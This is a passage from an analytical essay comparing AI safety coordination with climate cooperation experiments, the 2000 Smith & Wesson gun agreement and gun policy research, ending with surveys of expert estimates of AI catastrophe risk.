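Carbon dioxide is a harder case in nearly every way. It comes from almost all economic activity, its substitutes were expensive until recently, and an equally strong trade penalty would have to cover far more than a few chemicals.

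### What a known threshold changes

Climate diplomats have tried to use the danger of climate change itself as the penalty for failing to cooperate. If everyone knows that warming beyond some point brings catastrophe, fear of crossing that point might make countries cooperate, as trade restrictions did in protecting the ozone layer. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg.

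The students played in forty groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, which stood for emission cuts. Every chip bought returned €0.05 to each player in the group, but each player lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Players also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, which ensured that nobody finished in debt. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. In some groups the players knew only a range for the threshold, the loss or both, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the value at the end.

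| What players knew | Average proposal | Average pledges, whole group | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, almost everyone bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures came from a single player who bought far fewer. When the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed more but bought about half as much. They pledged less than they had proposed and bought far less than they had pledged. In questionnaires afterwards, players said they had used proposals to get others to contribute.

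The prices explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each. The tenth player can buy the last 15 chips for €6 and get €0.75 back, avoiding a €15 loss for a net €5.25. If the other nine buy nothing, no single player can reach 150, and every chip costs more than it returns. Each player should therefore contribute if the others will, which makes this an assurance game. The players could also talk before buying chips.

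If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. The cheap chips only get the group to 100, where disaster is still certain, so reducing the risk takes chips that cost €1. The group gains from each of these but the buyer loses €0.80, so the players again face a prisoner's dilemma.

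Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. The average loss is €15 with or without this uncertainty, and even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than the €5.25 needed to prevent it. This is consistent with the example of Alder and Birch, the two invented AI companies whose cooperation failed because one of them thought a disaster would be mild. They disagreed about the loss, whereas the students all faced the same range of losses.

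If the possible values of the threshold span *R* chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, so it is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers the €1 price only if players know the threshold to within a range of less than about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five ranges and a hundred students for each.

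| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment contributed enough for at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the 140–160 treatment, no group had any chance. Each treatment had only ten groups, and the results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 figures so closely that they probably come from the same groups. Still, the sharp drop in cooperation occurs where the theory predicts.

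Real climate thresholds are much less certain than this. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets become unstable somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The record since Paris also resembles the bottom rows of the experiment. Governments agreed to limit warming to well below 2°C, but their pledges would lead to 2.6°C and their policies to 2.8°C. This doesn't prove that threshold uncertainty is the cause, since strong domestic opposition would produce the same pattern.

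### Can a warning come in time?

As a tipping point gets closer, scientists may be able to narrow the range in which it could lie. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a game in groups of six over ten rounds, so that players could react to what the others had paid. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of what they had left if their group's payments fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

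Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that received no warning. A warning that narrowed the threshold's range to $84–156 did not improve the odds (38%). One that narrowed it to $108–132 raised contributions to the level of groups that knew the threshold, and the chance of success rose to 61%. The rise in contributions was statistically significant, but the rise in success was not. These groups would have been certain to avoid the loss if each member had contributed $22, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much. Most aimed for the middle of the range, which left them with about a 50% chance of disaster.

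The 42% contrasts with the one-shot games of Barrett and Dannenberg, where groups facing a wide range of possible thresholds almost always failed. Repeated rounds let people see whether others keep their word, which seems to partly offset the harm from uncertainty, though the two experiments differ in other ways too. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold.

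A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a 2026 manuscript by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a similar game played online by 750 people in groups of five. Every group that knew the threshold was 100 tokens, half of what the players owned, reached it. When the known threshold was 150 tokens, only 64% did, so knowing where the danger lies is not enough if avoiding it is expensive. Other groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was around 150. They gave much more from then on, but only 28% to 36% reached 150, about the same as groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the start (28%).

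### Free riding or a fight at home

All these experiments treat a country as a single player. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) think this misses most of the politics. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites and found little evidence that governments hold back because others might free ride. Governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and whether or not a treaty deals with free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger think the main conflict is within each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. If they are right, diplomats have spent decades designing treaties to prevent free riding when the main obstacle was domestic conflict.

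Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that Aklin and Mildenberger tested predictions that the theory of collective action does not make. Standard models do not imply that countries copy each other's policies or that they do nothing without a treaty. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm worldwide, $20 of it in one country. That country gains from any cut that costs less than $20 a tonne, so it will make those cuts without a treaty, whatever others do. It will skip every cut that costs between $20 and $100. The country is free riding, yet its policy does not depend on what others do, just as a player's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma does not depend on what the other player does.

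Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic. But if a free rider may act or not act, with or without a treaty, then the behavior that Aklin and Mildenberger describe cannot confirm the theory either. Aklin and Mildenberger make this point in the title of their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). They had already conceded in 2020 that the two accounts often predict the same observations.

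Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tests a more specific version of the free-riding theory, in which a country does less when others do more. He counted the climate laws of 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024 and found the reverse. When other countries passed 10% more laws in one year, a given country was two to three percentage points more likely to pass one the next year. Other countries passed more laws after Joe Biden won the 2020 US election, which made more American effort likely. After Donald Trump won in 2016, they passed slightly fewer laws rather than compensating. Melnick suggests that countries learn from each other whether green policies are worthwhile.

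His results are evidence against that version of free riding, but he says they are mostly correlations. The estimate for 2020 uses laws passed up to about four years before and after the election, a period that includes the pandemic and the spending that followed it. A country that learns from its neighbors can still do less than it would if it counted the harm to everyone else.

American policy is a rougher test of whether domestic conflict or free riding better explains what governments do about climate change. The United States has joined or left the Paris Agreement four times in ten years, each time after a change of president or shortly before one, while the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide and the behavior of other countries changed much less. Domestic conflict explains this timing far better than free riding does. It is less clear why governments that favor climate policy also do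 so much less than they say is necessary. They may fear losing the next election or be leaving the expensive cuts to other countries. In 1997 the Senate unanimously objected both to the exemption for developing countries and to the harm to the American economy, and nobody can tell from the vote which objection mattered more.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. Free riding calls for penalties on countries that stay out, while domestic opposition calls for compensation for the losers or cheaper technology that creates more winners. The political scientist Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, argues for something closer to the second. He thinks the main obstacle is often that countries see too little reason to start, and that early movers can change this by making action cheaper for those that follow. The falling price of solar panels fits this argument well. Tingley and Tomz (2013),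 in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. Few wanted their own country to cut fossil fuels only if others did, but many supported economic sanctions against polluters. Voters seem more willing to support penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol than to make their own country's emissions cuts depend on what others do.

### Organized doubt

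People who would lose from a policy can also fight it by disputing the facts. By 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, had concluded that the balance of evidence pointed to a human influence on the climate. Scientists still didn't know how fast the world would warm, among other things, but they no longer seriously disputed that emissions were warming it.

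In April 1998, four months after Kyoto, the *New York Times* reported on a plan that industry representatives and allied policy groups had drafted at the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of the US oil industry. The drafting team included people from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity producer Southern Company. The team proposed to recruit and train scientists who were new to the public debate, and to spend $5 million over two years on a center that would supply material to politicians, journalists and schools. It defined victory as the point when average citizens recognized uncertainties in climate science and supporters of the Kyoto treaty appeared "out of touch with reality".

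Exxon's own scientists had been forecasting warming since the 1970s. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes found that most of the company's projections from 1977 to 2003 had been accurate. On average, the projections showed warming of about 0.2°C per decade. The 1998 plan was only a draft when it leaked, so it is better evidence of what its drafters wanted than of what they achieved.

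Such a campaign works if enough voters and legislators think it is too early to act, even if none of them believe the climate is safe. Scientists acknowledge that nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, and a lobbyist can quote that as if the whole subject were in doubt. Disputing the facts then becomes another way to pursue the distributive conflict, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether a country is unconvinced or unwilling.

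### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI has only four or five leading companies, so it looks more like the CFC industry than like the world's greenhouse gas emitters. In the chip game, which had ten players, a chip was worth ten times as much to the group as to its buyer. With four players it would be worth only four times as much, so private and joint interests would be closer. Having few companies also makes it easier for them to agree with one another, but their joint interest still leaves out everyone else who would suffer in a disaster, so what they agree on may not be safe for the public.

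The speed of AI development makes collective action harder than it is on climate. Warming builds up over decades, and a country that starts late still prevents some of the damage. The Paris Agreement gives governments five years between pledges, and AI companies go through several generations of models in that time. Repeated rounds helped players in the study by Hurlstone and colleagues, but with AI there may be too few rounds, or they may come too quickly for anyone to check whether the others kept their word.

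Damage from AI is also harder to see than damage to the climate or the ozone layer. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from fuel statistics and satellites, and British scientists reported the ozone hole two years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. But an AI company's riskiest work may happen on its own computers before a product exists. Some harm from AI is already visible, but small incidents are weak evidence of whether a much larger one is coming. However, the heads of several AI companies warn of the danger themselves.

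An AI company that defects from a safety agreement may gain far more than a country that defects from a climate agreement. AI companies believe that building advanced AI first could shut their rivals out of the market, whereas a country that burns more coal gets cheap energy but doesn't shut its rivals out of a market. The most encouraging development in climate policy is that clean energy has become cheap enough for countries to adopt out of self-interest. AI safety has no equivalent yet, but research that made safer models more useful to customers would help create one.

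AI looks worst compared with climate change when it comes to identifying the threshold for disaster. Climate negotiators can state their limit in degrees, but nobody knows which level of AI capability would be dangerous, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. The chip game offers some hope, because players can tolerate a wider range of possible thresholds when the potential loss is larger. If a disaster cost each player €30 instead of €15, players could cooperate with a range of up to about 31 chips instead of 15. People who expect an AI catastrophe to be enormous could therefore have reason to hold back even with a vague idea of where it begins, but they would need rivals who expect the same.

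Companies or governments could instead negotiate a limit. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to set the threshold because nobody would have found a political one credible. A negotiated limit on AI has the same weakness, because nothing will probably happen when a developer goes slightly past it. The parties would have to provide the deterrent themselves, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. Restricting access to advanced chips or large markets might work, because a few countries control both, but those countries would first have to agree to do it.

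## Gun regulation in the United States

Disputes about climate change and AI are partly about how large a future danger is. Gun deaths in the United States are happening now and the government counts them, yet people still disagree about the remedy. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, about 44,400 people died of gunshot wounds in 2024. About 27,600 of these deaths were suicides and 15,400 were homicides.

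Many gun laws are popular. *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (Smart, Morral and Schell, 2021) cites polls from 2019 in which 72% to 77% of adults wanted buyers to need a license and 47% to 64% wanted to ban assault weapons, a loose term for semi-automatic guns with military features. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, nearly nine in ten Republicans and Democrats alike wanted to stop people with mental illnesses from buying guns. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. In 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, a bill to require background checks for more gun sales failed with 54 votes.

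### The Smith & Wesson agreement

In 1998 American cities began suing gun makers over the cost of gun violence, using tactics that had worked against tobacco companies. Smith & Wesson, the country's largest gun maker, soon faced about thirty lawsuits. In December 1999 the Clinton administration threatened another on behalf of the nation's 3,200 public housing authorities. *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, published by the advocacy site Smoking Gun, says officials called five gun makers and only Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, agreed to talk. The account relies heavily on the memoir of Andrew Cuomo, then the housing secretary. Glock joined the talks in February 2000 but dropped out weeks later. Its negotiator, unlike Shultz, didn't believe in "smart guns", which only an authorized person can fire.

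Smith & Wesson signed on March 17, 2000. HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, a summary by Cuomo's Department of Housing and Urban Development, lists the terms. The main ones were:

- Every gun would come with an external lock within 60 days and have an internal one within two years. Handguns would also need a hidden second serial number and a design that a child under six could not readily operate.
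- The company would spend 2% of its gun revenue on smart-gun technology and put it in all new models within three years.
- Dealers would have to accept a code of conduct. They could not sell a gun before the buyer's background check was complete, and they could not sell at a gun show unless every seller there ran checks. Someone buying several handguns could take one home and collect the rest after 14 days. Dealers also could not sell assault weapons or large-capacity magazines.
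- The company would act against dealers who broke the code or who had sold a disproportionate number of guns later traced to crimes. HUD (2000) estimated that 1.2% of dealers sold 57% of the guns used in crimes.
- A five-member commission, with one member chosen by the manufacturers, would oversee the agreement, and courts could enforce it.

In return, local governments would drop their lawsuits, and about half of them did. To reward gun makers that signed, Cuomo told housing authorities to prefer them when buying guns, and 28 cities and counties promised to do the same. Hausman, in Small Arms Review, quotes a spokesman who said the goal was to "squeeze manufacturers like a pincers".

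Two clauses depended on what other companies did. Smith & Wesson would put smart-gun technology in every new gun it made, including guns of existing models, only if the eight largest makers agreed. It would also match any stricter terms its rivals accepted if the companies signing such agreements sold at least half of the handguns in the country. These clauses protected it from being undercut on its most expensive promises, but it had to keep its other promises even if no rival signed anything.

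Shultz had expected other gun makers to follow, according to Bearing Arms' *Former Smith & Wesson CEO* (2021), but none did. Glock considered the deal for a few days, partly to protect its sales to police forces, then refused. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights group, condemned the deal as "craven self-interest", and a boycott began.

Accounts differ on who started the boycott. Smoking Gun blames the NRA. *How the NRA nearly put Smith & Wesson out of business*, a 2018 Washington Post article, says that the NRA did not specifically call for a boycott, but that other gun groups organized boycotts and a major wholesaler and many retailers joined in. Smith & Wesson's sales fell by nearly 40% in the following year, and Shultz had left by September 2000. Tomkins, the British owner, had bought the company for more than $100 million in 1987. In May 2001, Tomkins sold it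 for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, a small American company that also took on $30 million of debt.

The boycott probably doesn't explain the whole loss. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported in the week of the sale that handgun sales had dropped nationwide and that one of Georgia's biggest gun shops was selling about 20% less than a year earlier.

It is also unclear how much Smith & Wesson had given up. The NRA told dealers that the code covered every gun in their stores, whoever made it. In a statement published in April 2000, Smith & Wesson said that the code covered only its own guns and that the agreement mostly formalized what it already did. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, called the agreement a sham in *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000). The company had therefore angered its customers without satisfying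 some of the people who wanted the reforms.

Nobody enforced the agreement, and the George W. Bush administration abandoned it in 2001. Smith & Wesson's new owners tried to win back gun buyers. The company reported that sales in the three months to January 2003 were 15% higher than a year earlier, though it later restated those accounts. According to Quartz, it began selling the M&P 15, a military-style rifle, in 2006.

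In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which shields gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns. People can still sue a company over a defective product or for knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of Sandy Hook victims used the marketing exception to get a $73 million settlement from the insurers of the gun maker Remington in 2022. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a suit by Mexico against Smith & Wesson and a gun wholesaler.

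### Why the other gun makers waited

A shooting costs a gun maker almost nothing unless somebody can sue. The lawsuits changed gun makers' incentives, as a fine can change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, but only while the makers expected the suits to continue. Thirteen states, including Bush's Texas, had already barred cities from suing. Cuomo says the other makers decided to wait for the 2000 election because a Bush victory would bring them immunity. He had reason to blame something other than his own deal, but waiting would have made sense for the makers.

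Suppose the lawsuits would cost a gun maker $100 million if they continued, and signing would cost it $40 million in lost sales. If the company is sure the lawsuits will continue, it signs. If it sees more than a 60% chance that the next government will end them, it does better by holding out. If a boycott raises the cost of signing to $70 million, holding out is better when that chance is above 30%. Other makers therefore had less reason to sign after seeing what happened to Smith & Wesson.

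Smith & Wesson had what Askell and colleagues call high exposure, meaning that it lost a great deal by cooperating alone. Its customers could easily buy a similar gun from a competitor. Many left because they objected to the terms of the agreement, not because a rival offered a cheaper or better gun. If more rivals had signed, these customers would have had fewer alternatives, but they would still have objected to the terms.

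### The gun-rights case

Gun owners who joined the boycott also faced a collective action problem, and they solved it, so calling the outcome a failure of coordination describes only one side. Each of them could have bought a Smith & Wesson and left the protest to others, but enough of them refused to buy one for the boycott to work. *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000), published by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, described the company as surrendering while its competitors had to "carry on the fight for the Second Amendment".

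The Second Amendment protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that this includes an individual's right to have a handgun at home for self-defense. People who see gun ownership as a constitutional right expect the government to justify limiting it, as it would have to for a limit on speech. They don't judge a gun law only by how many lives it saves, as they might an ordinary safety rule.

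Self-defense is also a practical argument against gun regulation. Kopel (2000), in *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I*, objected to the agreement's limits on magazines because people defending themselves have sometimes had to fire more than 11 rounds. He also noted that the agreement let the police and the military buy guns without the restrictions, which he took to mean that officials wanted effective weapons for themselves but not for ordinary people. On this view, a safety feature that delays or disables a gun can lead to deaths that are not counted as gun deaths.

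Many gun owners also distrust small steps toward regulation. If a registry of gun owners makes later confiscation easier, somebody who thinks the registry itself is harmless may still oppose it, because a promise to stop there doesn't bind the next legislature. NRA-ILA noted that Smith & Wesson's owner was from Britain, where handguns were already illegal. The NRA also complained that the agreement imposed policies that Congress, state legislatures and judges had rejected. That complaint is about who should set gun policy, so it would apply even if every term in the agreement were sensible.

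### What gun policy experts disagree about

Smart and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, tried to measure how much of the disagreement over gun policy comes from different goals and how much from different predictions. They combined surveys from 2016 and 2020, with 173 respondents in all, including academic researchers, people nominated by advocacy groups and other organizations, policy commentators and congressional staff. Of the 299 people RAND reached in 2020, 136 replied.

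The experts rated 19 policies from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) and estimated how each would affect ten outcomes. For eight outcomes, including gun suicides, gun homicides, mass shootings and hunting, they gave a percentage change. For the other two, privacy and the right to bear arms, they chose a point on a scale of threat or protection. Each expert saw only some of the questions, and the researchers used statistics to estimate the missing answers. On average, 60 people answered each question about an effect.

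The ratings split the experts into two groups with almost no overlap. The 26 experts in one group preferred permissive laws and felt close to the NRA, while the 147 in the other preferred restrictive laws and felt close to gun-control groups. RAND did not draw a representative sample, so these numbers do not show how common each view is.

If both groups have the same goals, a single formula should convert any expert's predictions into that expert's ratings, but each group will need its own formula if one cares more about homicide and the other more about privacy. Smart and colleagues tried both approaches and found a correlation between predicted and actual ratings of 0.87 with a single formula and 0.88 with separate ones. The single formula came within one point of the actual rating 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the separate formulas. Both groups gave their highest ratings to laws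 they expected to reduce gun homicides, followed by those they expected to reduce gun suicides. The researchers conclude that different predictions explain almost all of the disagreement.

The two groups' predictions sometimes differed greatly. The median restrictive expert expected a license requirement for buying guns to cut gun homicides by 10%, and the median permissive expert expected no effect. Permissive experts thought getting a gun lowers the owner's risk of being murdered by 25%, while restrictive experts thought it raises the risk by 10%. If a law prevented 100 gun suicides, restrictive experts expected four more suicides by other means, and permissive experts expected 50. However, the groups' median predictions were in opposite directions for only six of the 190 combinations of policy and outcome. Far more often, one group expected an effect and the other expected none.

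Smart and colleagues warn that people may adjust their predictions to suit the laws they already prefer, which would produce the same pattern in the survey. The survey also asked about the right to bear arms. The median restrictive expert thought that none of the 19 policies would affect it, and the median permissive expert thought that 18 would. It is unclear whether these answers count as predictions, because they depend on what the right includes, which no study of crime rates could settle.

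Restrictive and permissive experts both expected taxes on guns and ammunition to have little or no effect on deaths and to reduce gun sales or recreational shooting somewhat. Yet restrictive experts gave the taxes a median rating of 4, while permissive experts gave them 1. The clearest difference was that permissive experts saw a serious threat to gun rights and privacy. The statistical model counts this as a difference in predictions, but it looks more like a difference in values. The survey is good evidence that both sides want fewer people to die, but weaker evidence that they would agree if they had the facts.

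### The missing research

Evidence about gun violence has been slow to accumulate. In 1993, a study funded by the CDC found that people with a gun at home were more likely to be murdered there. The NRA accused the agency of campaigning against guns. In 1996, Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the CDC from spending its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not forbid research, but Congress also cut $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before, and the CDC largely stopped funding such research.

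For nearly 25 years the federal government provided almost no money for studying gun laws, according to RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022). NRA-ILA (2018) disputes that this held research back, noting that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent more than $11 million on projects related to gun violence between 2014 and 2017. That is under $3 million a year, at a time when gun deaths exceeded 30,000 a year. In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC may study gun violence, and at the end of 2019 it approved $25 million a year for the CDC and NIH to fund such research.

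Small studies cannot resolve the disagreements in the survey. In a state with 300 gun homicides a year, chance alone typically moves the number by about 17 (the square root of 300). A law that prevents 5% of the homicides saves 15 lives, too few to stand out from the random variation. To detect the effect, researchers need good records from many states over many years, and they must rule out everything else that changed at the same time. Until somebody funds that work, people who predict a 5% drop and people who predict none can both keep their opinions, and voters follow the experts they already trust. As with organized doubt about climate science, the uncertainty helps those who want to keep the current rules.

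RAND has reviewed this research since 2016. The fifth and last edition of its review covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition (RAND, 2026). RAND's highest grade for evidence, "supportive", requires a fairly large number of studies with consistent and precise results. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) summarizes the grades. The table shows them next to the median ratings from the expert survey.

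| Policy | Permissive experts | Restrictive experts | RAND's grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe storage, to keep guns from children | 3 | 4 | Supportive: fewer gun deaths among the young |
| Minimum age above the federal one | 2 | 5 | Supportive: fewer gun suicides among the young |
| "Stand your ground" (no duty to retreat before using deadly force) | 4.5 | 1 | Supportive: more homicides |
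| Waiting period before purchase | 1.5 | 5 | Moderate: fewer gun suicides and fewer homicides |
| Background checks for private sales | 2 | 5 | Moderate: fewer homicides |
| No guns for people under domestic violence restraining orders | 3 | 5 | Moderate: fewer killings of partners |
| License to purchase | 1 | 5 | Limited: fewer homicides |
| "Red flag" orders, which take guns from people judged dangerous | 2.5 | 5 | Limited: fewer suicides |

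RAND also finds supportive evidence that violent crime and homicides rise when states must issue a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria. For most laws, the evidence on mass shootings is inconclusive because the events are rare.

Strong evidence and expert agreement do not always go together in the table. Safe storage has both, but the experts were almost as far apart as possible on stand-your-ground laws. The evidence that those laws increase gun homicides had reached the top grade by 2020, according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). But many of the experts answered in 2016 and nobody has asked them again, so it is unknown how many have changed their minds.

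The review has limited power to persuade gun owners. Few good studies exist on defensive gun use or hunting, which many owners care about most, so the review has little to report on them. Some owners also don't trust the source. *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, an article by Williams for the Second Amendment Foundation, disputes no particular study but rejects all of the findings because Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold, has paid for the work since 2018.

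### The 2022 law and the courts

In May 2022 an 18-year-old killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, its first major gun law in almost thirty years, with the votes of 15 Republican senators. The act requires a longer background check for buyers under 21, including a search of juvenile records. It prohibits more people convicted of violence against a dating partner from having guns, and it creates federal crimes of gun trafficking and of buying a gun for someone who is barred from having one. It also pays for mental health care, school safety and state crisis programs, including those under red flag laws.

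Much of this is about keeping guns from people the law already considers dangerous, which is where the experts in RAND's survey disagreed least. Congress left out the measures that divided them most, such as an assault weapons ban and licensing. It offered states money for red flag laws, which permissive experts viewed slightly negatively, but didn't require states to pass them. The two parties could agree on a package because neither had to accept the other's general view of guns. The NRA still opposed it.

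On the day the Senate passed the act, the Supreme Court made many other gun laws harder to defend. Its decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* recognized a right to carry a handgun in public. It also held that a gun law must fit the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation. A state can no longer defend a law by showing that its benefit to public safety outweighs its burden on gun owners. Better research may therefore change legislators' minds but make little difference in court.

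Some gun laws can survive the new test. In 2024 the Court voted 8 to 1 to uphold the federal ban on guns for people under domestic violence restraining orders. In 2025 it declined to hear a challenge to Maryland's assault weapons ban, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it should take up the question soon. Early in 2026 it heard cases on whether Hawaii can require people to get a shop owner's permission before bringing in a gun, and whether the government can disarm habitual drug users. RAND's 2026 edition says *Bruen* "fundamentally altered" the standard for judging gun laws, while Williams says it returned the standard to normal. State gun laws have also grown more different from one another, and more than half of states now let people carry a concealed gun without a permit.

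### Where guns differ from AI

Smith & Wesson lost much of its business and later recovered, because a company that sells fewer guns one year can sell more the next. An AI company that fell behind while keeping a safety promise might never catch up, if its executives are right about how much depends on being first. But its customers probably care much less about how long it tests a model than gun owners cared about the terms Smith & Wesson accepted in 2000, so it has less reason to fear a boycott.

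The Constitution explicitly protects gun ownership but not AI development, though AI companies may invoke other rights, such as free speech. Opinions about guns have also been part of people's political identity for decades, often along with their party and where they live. Views on AI are newer and less divided by party, so evidence and argument may still persuade people who would not change their minds about guns.

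Gun deaths mostly happen one or two at a time, in every state and every year. That makes them easy to overlook, but it also gives researchers thousands of cases to study whether a law works. Everyday harms from AI, such as fraud, may also provide many cases, but a catastrophe would not. Even mass shootings, which happen every year, are too rare for RAND to say much about which laws prevent them.

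## How experts disagree about AI risk

Unlike experts on gun policy, who have thousands of deaths a year to study, experts on AI risk argue largely about a disaster that has never happened. Some of their estimates of its probability differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A disagreement that large can block cooperation by itself, as the example of Alder and Birch showed.

### What the latest surveys found

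*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. They rated only risks they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

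The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on that scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming that companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or self-replication. They gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for concentration of power and 16.6% for competitive races. The average estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic precautions, the estimates fell to 7% for races and to 12% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks.

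The rounds are meant to clear up misunderstandings, so the disagreements left at the end are informative. Saeri and colleagues counted the experts as reaching consensus only when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median answer was that a group is "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". They mostly agreed that users and the public are the most exposed, and that the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, bear the greatest responsibility. But they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is. When asked to pick the three risks that worried them most, their choices varied widely, and only 27% chose even the most popular option, weapons and cyberattacks.

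Even if more data led experts to agree on how likely an AI risk is and who is exposed to it, they could still disagree about who should be responsible for it. One participant compared AI developers to knife makers, who would end up selling only blunt knives if the law held them responsible for stabbings. Another thought the "upstream" companies should bear most of the responsibility, as social media platforms should for misinformation.

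The Delphi percentages probably run high, since people who specialize in a risk tend to rate it as more likely, and some of the experts nominated themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is broader, covering AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

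If such an event happens, the experts put the chance that it happens by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying this by their probability that it happens at all gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. The panel also counted intangible harms, which explains some of the difference but probably not all.

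LEAP also asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

| Catastrophe caused by AI before the end of | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Two experts who agree on every line of this table can still disagree fivefold about the risk this century if one expects the slow scenario and the other expects the rapid one.

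Some forecasters gave low odds of AI causing a very high death toll because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. Their estimates depend on collective action succeeding, so they are a poor argument that it is unnecessary.

### Eight weeks of argument

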